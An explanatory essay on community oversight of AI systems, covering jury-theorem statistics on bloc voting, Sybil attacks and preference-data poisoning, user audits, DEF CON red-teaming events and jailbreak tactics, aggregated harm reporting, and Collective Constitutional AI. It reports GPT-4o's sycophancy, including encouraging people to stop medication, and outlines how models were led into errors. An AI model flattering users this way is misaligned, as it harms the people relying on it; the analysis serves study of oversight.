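# Community participation in overseeing AI systems: what it achieves, how it is manipulated and what makes it reliable

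## What community oversight is, and why numbers alone do not make it reliable

Community oversight of artificial intelligence means that people outside a developer's staff examine AI systems, judge them or help set limits on them. These people may be users, volunteers, independent researchers, residents of a town whose council has bought a system, or members of the public who answer a government's request for comments. Some organisers choose whom to ask, while others accept open input, which means reports, ratings, votes, feedback or comments that anyone, or nearly anyone, can submit.

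The usual argument for community oversight is that outsiders can catch flaws that developers miss. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, points out that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly once customers use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. Outsiders bring other knowledge, independence and speed. The philosopher John Dewey made the same point about government long before, when he wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows better than the shoemaker where it pinches. Another argument is that fairness requires giving people a say in the systems that affect them, whether or not the systems improve as a result.

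Neither argument shows that the input is accurate. People who want to mislead can use an open channel too, and a large turnout protects against them less than it seems to.

### Evidence, advice and decision

The public may hold any of three powers over an AI system. People can supply evidence, as when a user reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a drug. They can give advice, which somebody else weighs before deciding. Or they can make the decision themselves, and the result of their vote or discussion takes effect.

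The division follows the political scientist Archon Fung, whose *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006) sorts public participation partly by how much authority it carries. Sometimes participants need only complain. In a consultation, officials commit to receiving input but keep the power to decide. Where participants have the most authority, as in a New England town meeting, their decisions become policy.

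Inflated numbers affect reports, advice and binding counts differently. Reviewers can check a report about a drug dose, so one accurate report is enough to establish a fault, and a thousand false ones only waste their time. With advice, the number of people who hold a view is itself information, but a reviewer who suspects the number can discount it. When a count decides the outcome, the result takes effect without review, so anyone who controls the count can determine the result.

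Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks these powers from worse to better on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She called it tokenism when people may advise but powerholders keep the right to decide. Fung objects that the ladder mixes measuring influence with approving of it, and that consultation is sometimes the better role. He seems to be right about open input, because an organiser who lets an open count settle a decision gives control to whoever can add the most entries. Even so, officials can still ignore advice they have no duty to answer, as Arnstein complained.

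Most participation in AI has stopped at advice. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research papers on self-described participatory projects. Only 8 projects gave participants any input into the model itself, such as its features or objective, and none let them rule out AI as the solution. Of the 68 that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 engaged with them only once. Research projects are an imperfect guide to companies, but *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a survey of AI practitioners, also found limits on who gets asked. Of the practitioners surveyed, 58% involved typical end users, while 11% involved people who are affected without being users, even though 32% said that their system affected such people.

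### The channels, and the path from submission to action

| Channel | What people submit | Power it usually carries |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reports | An account of something that went wrong or could go wrong | Evidence |
| User audits and red teaming | Findings from a structured search for harmful behaviour by users or affected people (audit), or from deliberate probing for failures before they do damage (red teaming) | Evidence |
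| Ratings | A judgment on whether an answer or a correction is accurate or helpful | Advice, or a decision where a score triggers action automatically |
| Votes | A choice between the answers of competing models, counted into a public ranking | A decision about the ranking, advice to everyone who reads it |
| Preference feedback | Thumbs up or down, or choices between answers, which a developer uses to train a model toward what people prefer | Close to a decision, since training can use the input without anybody reading it |
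| Consultations | Comments on proposed rules for a model, or on proposed law | Advice |

The process is much the same in every row. Somebody submits an input, and the operator accepts or rejects it depending on who sent it and whether the matter is in scope. (The operator can instead choose participants first, by inviting people at random from a defined population.) An aggregation rule then combines the accepted inputs into one result. The rule may be a majority, an average, a fitted score, or a bridging rule, which rewards agreement among people who usually disagree. A person or a program reviews the result, and somebody then acts on it or does not.

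Input can be lost or misdirected at any of these steps even when nobody means harm. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They define a flaw broadly as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that the reporting channels existed, or which one applied. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Google's vulnerability programme accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack that the company defines. One OpenAI form has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Long forms make reports easier to sort but discourage people from writing them.

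Reports are harder to review because the forms do not ask for enough detail. Anthropic's model Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes and reaches users through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products, yet most forms have a standard field only for the model's name. Recipients also do not pass reports on by default, so a person who finds a flaw common to many developers' models has to report it to each developer.

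The written rules are weakest on the last step. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that governance frameworks recommend participation but rarely contain a mechanism that binds community input to a change in the system. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) treats this gap as itself a harm, because a public agency that logs people's testimony and returns no substantive answer damages their standing as political actors. It proposes that communities hold authority independently of the agency, for example through local ordinances or conditions in procurement contracts.

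A manipulator can interfere at the same steps, using false accounts to get past admission, bloc voting to skew aggregation, and a flood of reports to exhaust the reviewers. Mathematics is most useful at the aggregation step for working out how much interference a channel can withstand.

### The statistical case for crowds

The classic reason for trusting a large group is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each member is right with the same probability, greater than one half, independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains.

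Each vote is like the toss of a coin biased toward the right answer. A single toss may well land on the wrong side, but over many tosses the right side usually comes up more often. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. In the larger group, the average number of correct votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer people vote correctly, which seldom happens because it is roughly two standard deviations below the average.

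This large gain in accuracy from mediocre individual judgment depends on several conditions. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) lists the classical ones: the choice is between two options, one of which is objectively correct; voters have common interests; each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right; their private information is independent; and they vote sincerely, with a simple majority deciding.

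AI oversight sometimes meets some of the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem requires a question with a correct answer, such as "Does this answer contain a false statement?" A question such as "Which of these answers do you prefer?" may not have one, and then the theorem does not apply, though the count may still be useful for other purposes. The theorem also requires voters to be right more than half the time. Lay users who rate a persuasive but wrong medical answer may well fall short of that, and adding more of them then makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of 101 people is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Equal competence matters less, because in a very large group it is enough for members to be right more than half the time on average, even if many are not.

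### What a bloc does to a majority

If a bloc of 20 people who all vote for the wrong answer joins the 101, the correct answer needs 61 of the 121 votes. The honest voters supply 60.6 on average, so the chance that the correct answer wins falls from near certainty to about 50%.

| Wrong votes added to the 101 | Bloc's share of all votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98% |
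| 10 | 9.0% | 85% |
| 20 | 16.5% | 51% |
| 30 | 22.9% | 16% |

The general threshold takes a few lines. Let h be the number of honest voters and b the size of the bloc. On average the honest voters cast hp correct votes and h(1 − p) wrong ones, which gives the correct answer a lead of h(2p − 1). The bloc cancels that lead when

b = h(2p − 1).

Dividing by the total number of voters, h + b = 2ph, gives the bloc's share of the whole:

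b / (h + b) = (2p − 1) / (2p) = 1 − 1/(2p).

If honest voters are right 60% of the time, a bloc voting for the wrong answer needs 16.7% of all voters to overturn the majority. The bloc needs 9.1% if honest voters are right 55% of the time, about 2% if they are right 51% of the time, and 44% if they are right 90% of the time. A majority is therefore easiest to overturn on hard questions, where honest people are only slightly better than chance. Operators also have the most reason to want a crowd's help on these questions.

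Adding honest voters raises the number of accomplices an attacker needs, but not the share of all voters they must make up. It also makes the result change more sharply around that threshold. With 10,001 honest voters and p = 0.6, the majority is right about 99% of the time if the attacker's bloc makes up 15% of all voters, but only about 2% of the time if it makes up 18%. A few percentage points of membership, which the operator may have no way to measure, can therefore determine whether a large crowd is very safe or almost certainly wrong.

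The bloc defeats the theorem by breaking the condition on competence, because its members are right with probability zero. The threshold is the point at which the average competence of the whole group falls to one half. The bloc does not break independence in the formal sense, since a person who votes wrongly whatever happens is statistically independent of everyone else.

A group's influence on a vote depends on its share of the people who take part. If a service has 100,000 users and 101 of them vote, a bloc of 20 is 0.02% of the users but about a fifth of the voters. Fung observes that people who come to open meetings select themselves, and that groups with a special interest can stack these meetings in their favour.

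All of this assumes that every vote counts equally. Other rules can raise the share of saboteurs that a group can tolerate, but they don't remove the limit, and some do worse than a plain majority. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested ways of combining data labels from a pool of 40 ordinary workers, 5 experts and a growing number of saboteurs. A weighted vote did worse than a plain majority once saboteurs made up around 30% of the pool. Two methods that use probabilities instead of vote counts kept their accuracy until saboteurs reached about 35%, though such methods gave more erratic results as the number of saboteurs grew.

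### Honest crowds that err together

A crowd can fail just as badly without an attacker in it. Secret voting stops people from influencing one another's votes, but it does not make the votes statistically independent, because the votes may share a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evidence, concepts and methods, and circumstances such as noise or heat as possible common causes. For example, raters who all check a chatbot's legal answer against the same outdated website will make the same mistake.

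Suppose that in three cases out of four the available evidence is sound, and each of the 101 people is right 70% of the time. In the fourth case it misleads, and each is right 30% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is now almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it misleads, so it is right about 75% of the time, instead of the 98% it would reach if people judged independently. A bloc of 13 or 14 dishonest voters among independent people would do about the same damage. Extra honest voters can outnumber a bloc of fixed size, but they cannot raise this group's accuracy above 75%, because a very large group is right about as often as its evidence is sound. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* shows that in the limiting case, where everyone follows one signal that is right with probability p, the majority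 is also right with probability p, however many people vote.

People also copy each other. Braha and de Aguiar model a population in which most voters are free to change their minds and a few, called zealots, never do. At each step, one randomly chosen free voter either keeps their current view or adopts that of another randomly chosen person, free or zealot. If α zealots hold the correct view and β hold the wrong one, the share of free voters in a very large crowd who hold the correct view eventually follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The chance that the majority is right is the chance that this share exceeds one half.

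The paper presents this result as good news, since the majority does better than any single free voter whenever the correct side has more zealots than the wrong side (α > β). But the gain is modest. With three zealots on the correct side and two on the wrong side, each free voter is right 60% of the time, and the majority in a large crowd has a 69% chance of being right. If the wrong side has four zealots instead of two, that chance drops to 34%. These figures are the same for a crowd of ten thousand or a million, because the number of free voters drops out of the formula. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which adds contrarians to a similar model, also finds that the majority's advantage over a typical voter need not grow with the electorate.

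In Braha and de Aguiar's model, free voters never look at the evidence for themselves, and everyone hears everyone else equally. No real channel works quite like this, but the model still gives an operator a reason to hide running totals until people have voted.

### Open campaigning and coordinated manipulation

A wrong result can have several sources. Honest error is one person's mistake, and in a large group whose members judge independently, those who are right outvote it. Shared bias pushes many people's judgments in the same direction, because they rely on the same evidence or because certain kinds of people tend to take part, so the errors do not cancel out. In open campaigning, people with a common aim organise and openly ask others to join in. In coordinated manipulation, people act together and use a channel to deceive others about who is speaking, how many they are or what they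 believe.

Manipulation differs from sincere campaigning in that it involves deception, which a vote count cannot detect. Twenty sincere but mistaken campaigners shift a majority as much as twenty hired accounts do. Unanimity or a sudden surge in volume does not prove abuse either, since a successful campaign produces both.

Organising people to take part is legitimate in itself. Fung notes that people who volunteer tend to be richer and better educated than the general public, and some organisers deliberately recruit in low-income and minority communities to correct for this. A patients' group may also notice a pattern in a system's errors that no single patient could see. A rule against organised input would do the most harm to people who have no other way of being heard.

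The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, makes a similar distinction between organised campaigns and fraud in comments on proposed regulations. ACUS's draft *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2021) classes identical comments submitted by an organised campaign as "mass comments" and reserves the word "fraudulent" for comments in the name of people who did not submit them. The final text, ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), advises agencies to use software that removes duplicates and to encourage joint signatures. That seems the right way to treat a campaign when the public's role is to supply evidence or advice, because a thousand copies of one complaint are a single piece of evidence about the fault, though they also show that a thousand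 people cared enough to send it.

Social media companies face the same problem. Meta, the owner of Facebook, defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at its centre. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* cites the researcher Shannon McGregor, who says political campaigns routinely coordinate their supporters online. Meta itself says that many deceptive efforts do not meet its definition. The definition of manipulation given above also covers real people who use their own accounts and agree to mark accurate answers as false. This wider definition is harder to apply because beliefs are hard to observe, and an operator will often suspect such an agreement without being able to prove it.

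Fake accounts deserve their prominence because they make it easy to assemble a bloc of votes. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants through false or bought accounts, so the 20 wrong votes in the example need not come from 20 people. The term comes from work on computer networks that rely on redundancy, where one machine can fail without harm if enough others are sound. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under assumptions too extreme to hold in practice. But certification takes away anonymity, which an employee may need to report a flaw in their employer's system.

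Data poisoning instead targets a model's behavior, which the attacker tries to change by placing material in its training data. One person can attempt this from a single genuine account, and Sybil accounts make it possible to submit more material. Preference feedback is vulnerable because the ratings are also training data, so a dishonest rating can change the answers the model later gives to people who never took part in the rating. Deleting false accounts does not remove what a model has already learned from them, whereas an operator who finds such accounts behind a public ranking can delete their votes and recount.

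## How users and affected communities find harms that developers miss

Faked participation distorts fault reports less than it distorts votes, but collecting reports is worthwhile only if outsiders find faults that a developer's own staff would have missed.

### What outsiders know

Testers inside a company can look only for failures they have thought of, and they may not recognise a failure when they see one. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had all tried to involve users in testing AI products. One worked on software for a language that nobody on the development team spoke. Another worked for an American company that had few Asian employees and needed Japanese and Korean users to judge whether its labels for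 the sea between their countries would cause offence. A third practitioner's team asked crowd workers to flag offensive sentences, and the workers found many that the team's language models had missed.

People also recognise stereotypes about themselves that others overlook. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated pictures and noticed that the pictures mostly showed disabled people as wheelchair users, and as sad, lonely and incapable.

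Other faults appear only after release. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), users complained online that the model was encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them.

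These cases show that outsiders sometimes find harms that developers miss, but not how often. Successful searches are more likely to become known than fruitless ones, and none of these studies compared what a company's testers and a group of users found when given the same amount of time with the same system.

### A user audit, step by step

In a user audit, people use this knowledge in an organised search for harms. Deng, Wang and colleagues built WeAudit, a web tool that takes users through most of the steps. They tried it on Stable Diffusion, an open-source model that generates images from written prompts.

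People start looking for harms when an output seems wrong to them, though they often can't explain why. In early trials for an auditing tool, with 11 people aged 18 to 80, one participant noticed that the pictures of "poor people" all showed the same style of dress but could not say what was wrong with that. Most participants did not draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to. The tool therefore offers 50 examples from earlier expert audits, each with a short explanation and a suggestion to try prompts close to the user's own experience.

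Comparing outputs makes a fault easier to see. A student from Pakistan thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" were fine until the tool showed them beside pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. This suggests the hypothesis that the model draws some nationalities worse than others. The user can test it by changing one word of the prompt at a time, so that any difference in the pictures is more likely to come from that word.

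Users need several examples to support a hypothesis about an image generator, because the same prompt produces different pictures each time. Suppose a generator draws men and women equally often and shows six pictures per prompt. About 3% of those sets will contain only one sex, so a person who tries 30 prompts should expect about one such set by chance. Running the same prompt again is the simplest way to check whether a result was due to chance.

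The user then writes a report. WeAudit's form has separate questions for what the user saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected output would look like. Other people comment on the report in a forum, and checkers judge whether it is clear and whether they understand why its writer sees harm. This review shows whether the report makes sense to a stranger, but not whether the fault recurs, which a developer would have to confirm before trying to fix it.

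### What the WeAudit study found

The main study involved 45 students at one American university. After a ten-minute introduction, each student audited the model alone for 40 minutes, then answered a survey and joined a group discussion. For the next three weeks they could continue in the forum, where 17 of them posted 62 comments.

The students wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. On average, students took more than 12 minutes to submit their first report and tried about five sets of prompts per report. Because every student used the tool, the study cannot show how much they would have found without it.

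The students' reports covered a narrow range of problems. Of the 205 labels that identified the affected group, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Students who looked at more of the worked examples submitted more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but many of those reports were close variations on the examples. The tool also showed which subjects others had neglected. In the survey, 12 of the 45 students said this encouraged them to explore those subjects, though a large gap remained.

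Deng and colleagues then recruited 84 crowd workers to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers said they understood why the writer saw harm. Low agreement usually came from unclear writing. In a few cases, however, every researcher understood the harm but most checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these writers belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. Condorcet's theorem implies that when most checkers lack the experience needed to recognise a harm, a larger panel may be more likely to reject the report.

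Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI professionally read the reports. They valued the explanations of who might be hurt and why, which a thumbs-down does not provide. They said comments expressing surprise would also help them decide what to fix first, because they took surprise as a sign that a picture would attract attention on social media. This points to a risk of bad publicity for the company, which may not coincide with serious harm. The practitioners were reading about a model that was not their own product and describing how they might use such reports, so the study has no data on actual fixes.

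### Whose reports companies act on

The earlier interviews with 12 practitioners show why companies may not act on a good report. Companies that pay people to label data often discard the labels of anyone who disagrees with everyone else. In an audit, the person who disagrees may be the only one to recognise a slur. One practitioner imagined an "auditor number 39" who objects to a sentence that everyone else accepts. All 12 found it hard to combine such reports and said managers and colleagues wanted clear numbers. A product manager told one of them that presenting a complex account instead of a percentage was distracting and counterproductive.

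Eight of the 12 practitioners told Deng and colleagues that companies give some users' reports priority over others'. One said their business team would have to put a complaint from researchers at a major institute ahead of the same complaint from a single user at a community college. Six worried about publicity, especially if users ran the audit themselves. But practitioners also saw a benefit in giving users control, because a company that designs its own audit will rarely ask whether the product should exist at all.

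Some groups therefore collect evidence without the company's cooperation. IndieLabel, a research tool for end-user audits, lets people without technical training look for bias in a text classifier and write a report for those responsible. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, to gather data on YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of those videos, and people who did not speak English were affected most. FairFare collects rideshare drivers' pay data so that they can see whether a low fare was an exception or part of a pattern.

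### Bias bounties and public red teaming

A bias bounty is an open competition to find harmful biases in a system. Twitter ran its first in 2021, on the algorithm that cropped pictures in users' posts. Public red teaming opens red teaming to outsiders, usually at an event.

The best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a White House post, called it the first public assessment of its kind. Eight developers supplied language models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give these initial figures:

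| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 |
| Conversations with the models | 17,469 |
| Submissions | 6,384 |
| Accepted submissions | 2,702 |

By these counts the organisers accepted 42% of submissions, although the figure on the slides is 45.39%. An accepted submission met one of 21 set challenges but did not necessarily reveal a new fault. One challenge was to extract a credit card number that the organisers had hidden, and another was to repeat a known attack. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations, or 13% of the total. The challenge to find harmful behaviour that appeared only in languages other than English attracted 414, or 2.4%. The event therefore made little use of the knowledge of other languages that outsiders could have brought.

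OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main findings of the final report. The most useful may be that many successful approaches resembled normal use, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority about a subject until the model agreed with a false claim. People can therefore lead a model into the same errors without meaning to. However, the published conversations do not identify the companies, so a reader cannot tell whose model failed or check whether it later improved.

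According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), participants in 2023 looked for single prompts that made several models misbehave, whereas participants in the 2024 event practised reporting flaws in one model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. A successful report had to show that OLMo systematically fell short of the intended behaviour described in its documentation.

Language models fail some of the time even when they work as intended, so a single failure may not show that a developer's claim is wrong. Suppose a developer states in its documentation that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. One request that gets through is consistent with the claim, but 30 out of a fair sample of 100 would be strong evidence against it.

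*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The reviewing panel returned most submissions at the first stage, usually because they showed only one instance of a known type of failure. To keep people interested, the panel offered $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants could then mass-produce single failures for $50 each. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying the smaller prize for jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards by disguising the request. One security engineer complained about the change, then learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350.

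The organisers recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide the cases in which the model behaved properly. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. While processing the reports, the panel also found a fault in how the event's safety filter was set up. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to try again and refuse instead of blocking the answer.

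### How single complaints reveal a pattern

Users who never attend such an event can still report what happened to them. Dai and colleagues (2026) define aggregated individual reporting as a scheme that collects people's reports of their experience with one particular system and looks for patterns as the reports accumulate. Certain patterns trigger an action. The scheme can be run by the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an independent body. Dai and colleagues knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

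Two American databases from other fields show the value of looking for patterns across reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must answer each one, but Dai and colleagues found no sign that patterns across complaints had led the bureau to further enforcement. Someone may fall ill after a vaccination by coincidence, so officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine.

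To tell whether a group is over-represented among the complaints, an investigator must know the group's share of all users, called the base rate. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares the base rate with the group's share of the complaints.

Take an invented example. A town's chatbot answers questions about housing benefit for 50,000 people, 5,000 of whom write in Polish. The town receives 200 reports of wrong deadlines, including 50 from Polish speakers. They make up 10% of users and 25% of reports, so

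25% / 10% = 2.5.

Polish speakers appear among the reports 2.5 times as often as their numbers would suggest. This equals their relative risk, meaning their rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users, only if they send as many reports per wrong answer as users in general. Otherwise the investigator must divide by the difference in reporting:

relative risk = 2.5 / b,

where b is the number of reports per wrong answer among Polish speakers, divided by the same number for all users.

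| Value of b in the invented example | Polish speakers' risk compared with the average user |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (they report half as readily) | 5 times |
| 1 (they report equally readily) | 2.5 times |
| 2 (they report twice as readily) | 1.25 times |
| 2.5 | The same |

The town does not know b, but it may be able to put an upper limit on it. If it is confident that Polish speakers report no more than twice as readily as the average user, it can conclude that their risk is at least 25% above average.

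The number of reports matters as well as the share. If two of the first eight reports had come from Polish speakers, their share would also have been 25%. With no real difference in risk or reporting, Polish speakers would file at least two of eight reports about 19% of the time, but would almost never file 50 of 200. An investigator who checks dozens of groups after every report will eventually find a pattern produced by chance. The tests that Dai, Gradu and colleagues use require stronger evidence to account for the repeated checks and the number of groups.

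The town still can't tell from a relative risk how many people received a wrong deadline. Suppose one in 500 Polish speakers who got a correct answer mistakenly reports it. The 50 reports then imply about 408 wrong answers if one in ten people who got a wrong answer reports it, but only about 80 if half do. The town could find out which estimate is closer by checking a random sample of the chatbot's answers.

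Dai and colleagues tested the method on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Their tests would have identified men aged 18 to 29 as over-represented by a factor of more than two after 34 to 69 reports, between late February and late March 2021. However, they ran the tests years later, when they already knew which side effect to look for. In a second trial, they used records of refused mortgages and simulated who would have complained. The method again identified groups with higher rates of unjustified refusal, but the number of reports required ranged from as few as 60 for the fastest test to more than 1,000 for the most cautious.

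Coordinated false reports can make a group seem overrepresented in this calculation. If Polish speakers had sent only 20 of the 200 reports, their share of reports would match their share of users. Adding thirty false reports under Polish names would raise their share to 50 out of 230, or 2.2 times their share of users. The statistical tests assume that reports arrive independently, so an investigator should confirm a sample of the reports before acting on the pattern.

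Public databases of AI incidents cannot replace this kind of reporting. Many collect news stories, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that these capture only a fraction of all harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two databases it draws on define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harms that build up gradually. A rise in recorded incidents may reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more press interest.

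### Faults found and harm prevented

Finding a fault reduces harm only if somebody changes the system or the way people use it. The cases above differ widely in what happened after the fault was found.

| Case | What outsiders supplied | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| WeAudit | 164 reports | No repair observed |
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,702 accepted submissions | The organisers' initial figures do not cover repairs |
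| DEF CON 2024 | 200 flaw reports | The panel ruled on changes to OLMo's documentation |
| RegretsReporter | Data on regretted videos | YouTube disclosed no specific change |
| FairFare | Data on drivers' pay | Drivers organised, and the figures influenced legislation |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Complaints on social media | OpenAI withdrew the update |

One of the 12 interviewed practitioners worked on a team building a model to predict who would donate to an institution. The practitioner said the team spoke to earlier donors from minority backgrounds, realised that its data favoured rich white donors, and redefined the problem it wanted the model to solve. Nobody appears to have checked whether the new model was fairer.

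The ChatGPT case is the clearest documented repair. Withdrawing the April update probably spared some people dangerous advice, but nobody has estimated how many. The repair was unusually easy because OpenAI could return to the previous version. At about the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have reinforced someone's spiritual delusions. Some of these crises had begun before the update, so withdrawing it could not have solved the whole problem, and OpenAI announced no comparable repair. Dai and colleagues suggest this was because long personal stories on Reddit put less pressure on the company than a wave of similar posts on Twitter. The difficulty of the repair seems a better explanation, as they partly acknowledge.

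To measure how much harm a change prevented, researchers would need to know the rate of the harm before and after the change and how many people were using the system. A fall in complaints is not enough, since users may have given up on reporting.

### Unpaid work, missing people and unused findings

User audits can give companies useful labour for little or nothing. Participants may also have to look at disturbing material, and people from marginalised groups are often asked to do the most work. Paying for each finding doesn't fully solve this, because it leaves unsuccessful searches unpaid and rewards quantity, as the $50 prizes did. In an organised audit, paying for time is fairer, perhaps with a bonus for neglected subjects, as one practitioner proposed, but the employer still has to distinguish fruitless searches from pretended ones. People who submit brief complaints after being harmed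 may want a remedy more than a fee.

Volunteers are also unrepresentative. WeAudit relied on students, DEF CON relied on people who attend a hacking conference, and six of the 12 interviewed practitioners recruited mainly through personal contacts or existing users. This is a bigger problem for showing how common a fault is across the population than for proving that it exists. Volunteers also leave some subjects unexplored. No WeAudit report carried labels for both education and disability, but that doesn't show that the model treats disabled students well.

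The most serious objection is that companies may be unable or unwilling to use what people find. Better reporting forms would help companies that are unable. Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system called FLARE-AI that has only six required fields and adds questions based on the reporter's answers. It can send one standard report to several developers and public databases. Such a form also makes it easier to set aside worthless reports. But it takes outside pressure or a legal duty to respond, not just a better form, to make a company repair a fault when the repair would cost money and the people affected are not valuable customers.

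### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

Public pressure can also push a company in a direction that is not clearly safer. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth and described it as a companion, and others because they had built their work around it. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

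This model's April update had prompted complaints about sycophancy, though OpenAI had since withdrawn the update. Dai and colleagues also note that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on ChatGPT's Reddit forum grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. These posts are not enough to establish that the model caused the growth, or that such use was harmful on balance. Some people may have found comfort in the model, and removing it overnight could have hurt them.

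As far as anyone has shown, this was open campaigning and not coordinated manipulation. The complaints in April included examples of dangerous answers that OpenAI could examine, while the protests in August mainly expressed a preference. The number of protesters was good evidence of how many people cared, but not of whether the model was safe for them.

People harmed by a flattering model may be the least likely to report it, because its agreement does not feel like a fault. A partner or parent may notice the harm first, so a reporting channel for this kind of harm has to accept accounts from people close to the user as well as from users.

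## Public input into the rules that AI models follow

Users complained about GPT-4o, and later campaigned for it, after OpenAI had decided how the model should behave. Some developers and governments consult the public while they are still writing the rules. One well-documented attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that holds public deliberations about AI.

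### From votes to training data

Constitutional AI is a method of training a chatbot with a written list of principles, called a constitution. For each prompt in a large set, a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well.

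In the experiment, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. Anyone who had cast 30 votes could add a statement. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes each, though these totals work out at 38.)

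Staff exercised discretion at every step. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the experiment, is unusually open about these choices.

| Step | What staff decided |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | To ask only Americans, and only those who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it |
| Examples | Which 21 statements to show first, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution |
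| Moderation | Which statements to rewrite, and which to remove as duplicate, hateful, unclear, irrelevant or technically impossible |
| Selection | Which scoring rule to use, and where to set the cut-off |
| Merging | Which statements expressed the same idea, and that repetition should earn an idea no extra weight |
| Rewriting | How to turn "The AI should..." into an instruction for comparing answers |
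| Training | Which prompts to use, and how much weight to give harmlessness |
| Evaluation | Which tests to run |

Staff screened participants because people in the pilots had submitted off-topic statements. They accepted only people who had discussed generative AI in the past month and read about it in the past four. Huang and colleagues thought the screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the criteria were much stricter than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample probably represents a smaller and more attentive part of the public.

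Moderation left only 275 statements. Staff removed "The AI should report illegal activity", among others, because a constitution can't give a chatbot the means to report anything. That technical reason is sound, but the removal also prevented participants from voting on the unsettled question of how far an AI system should police its users.

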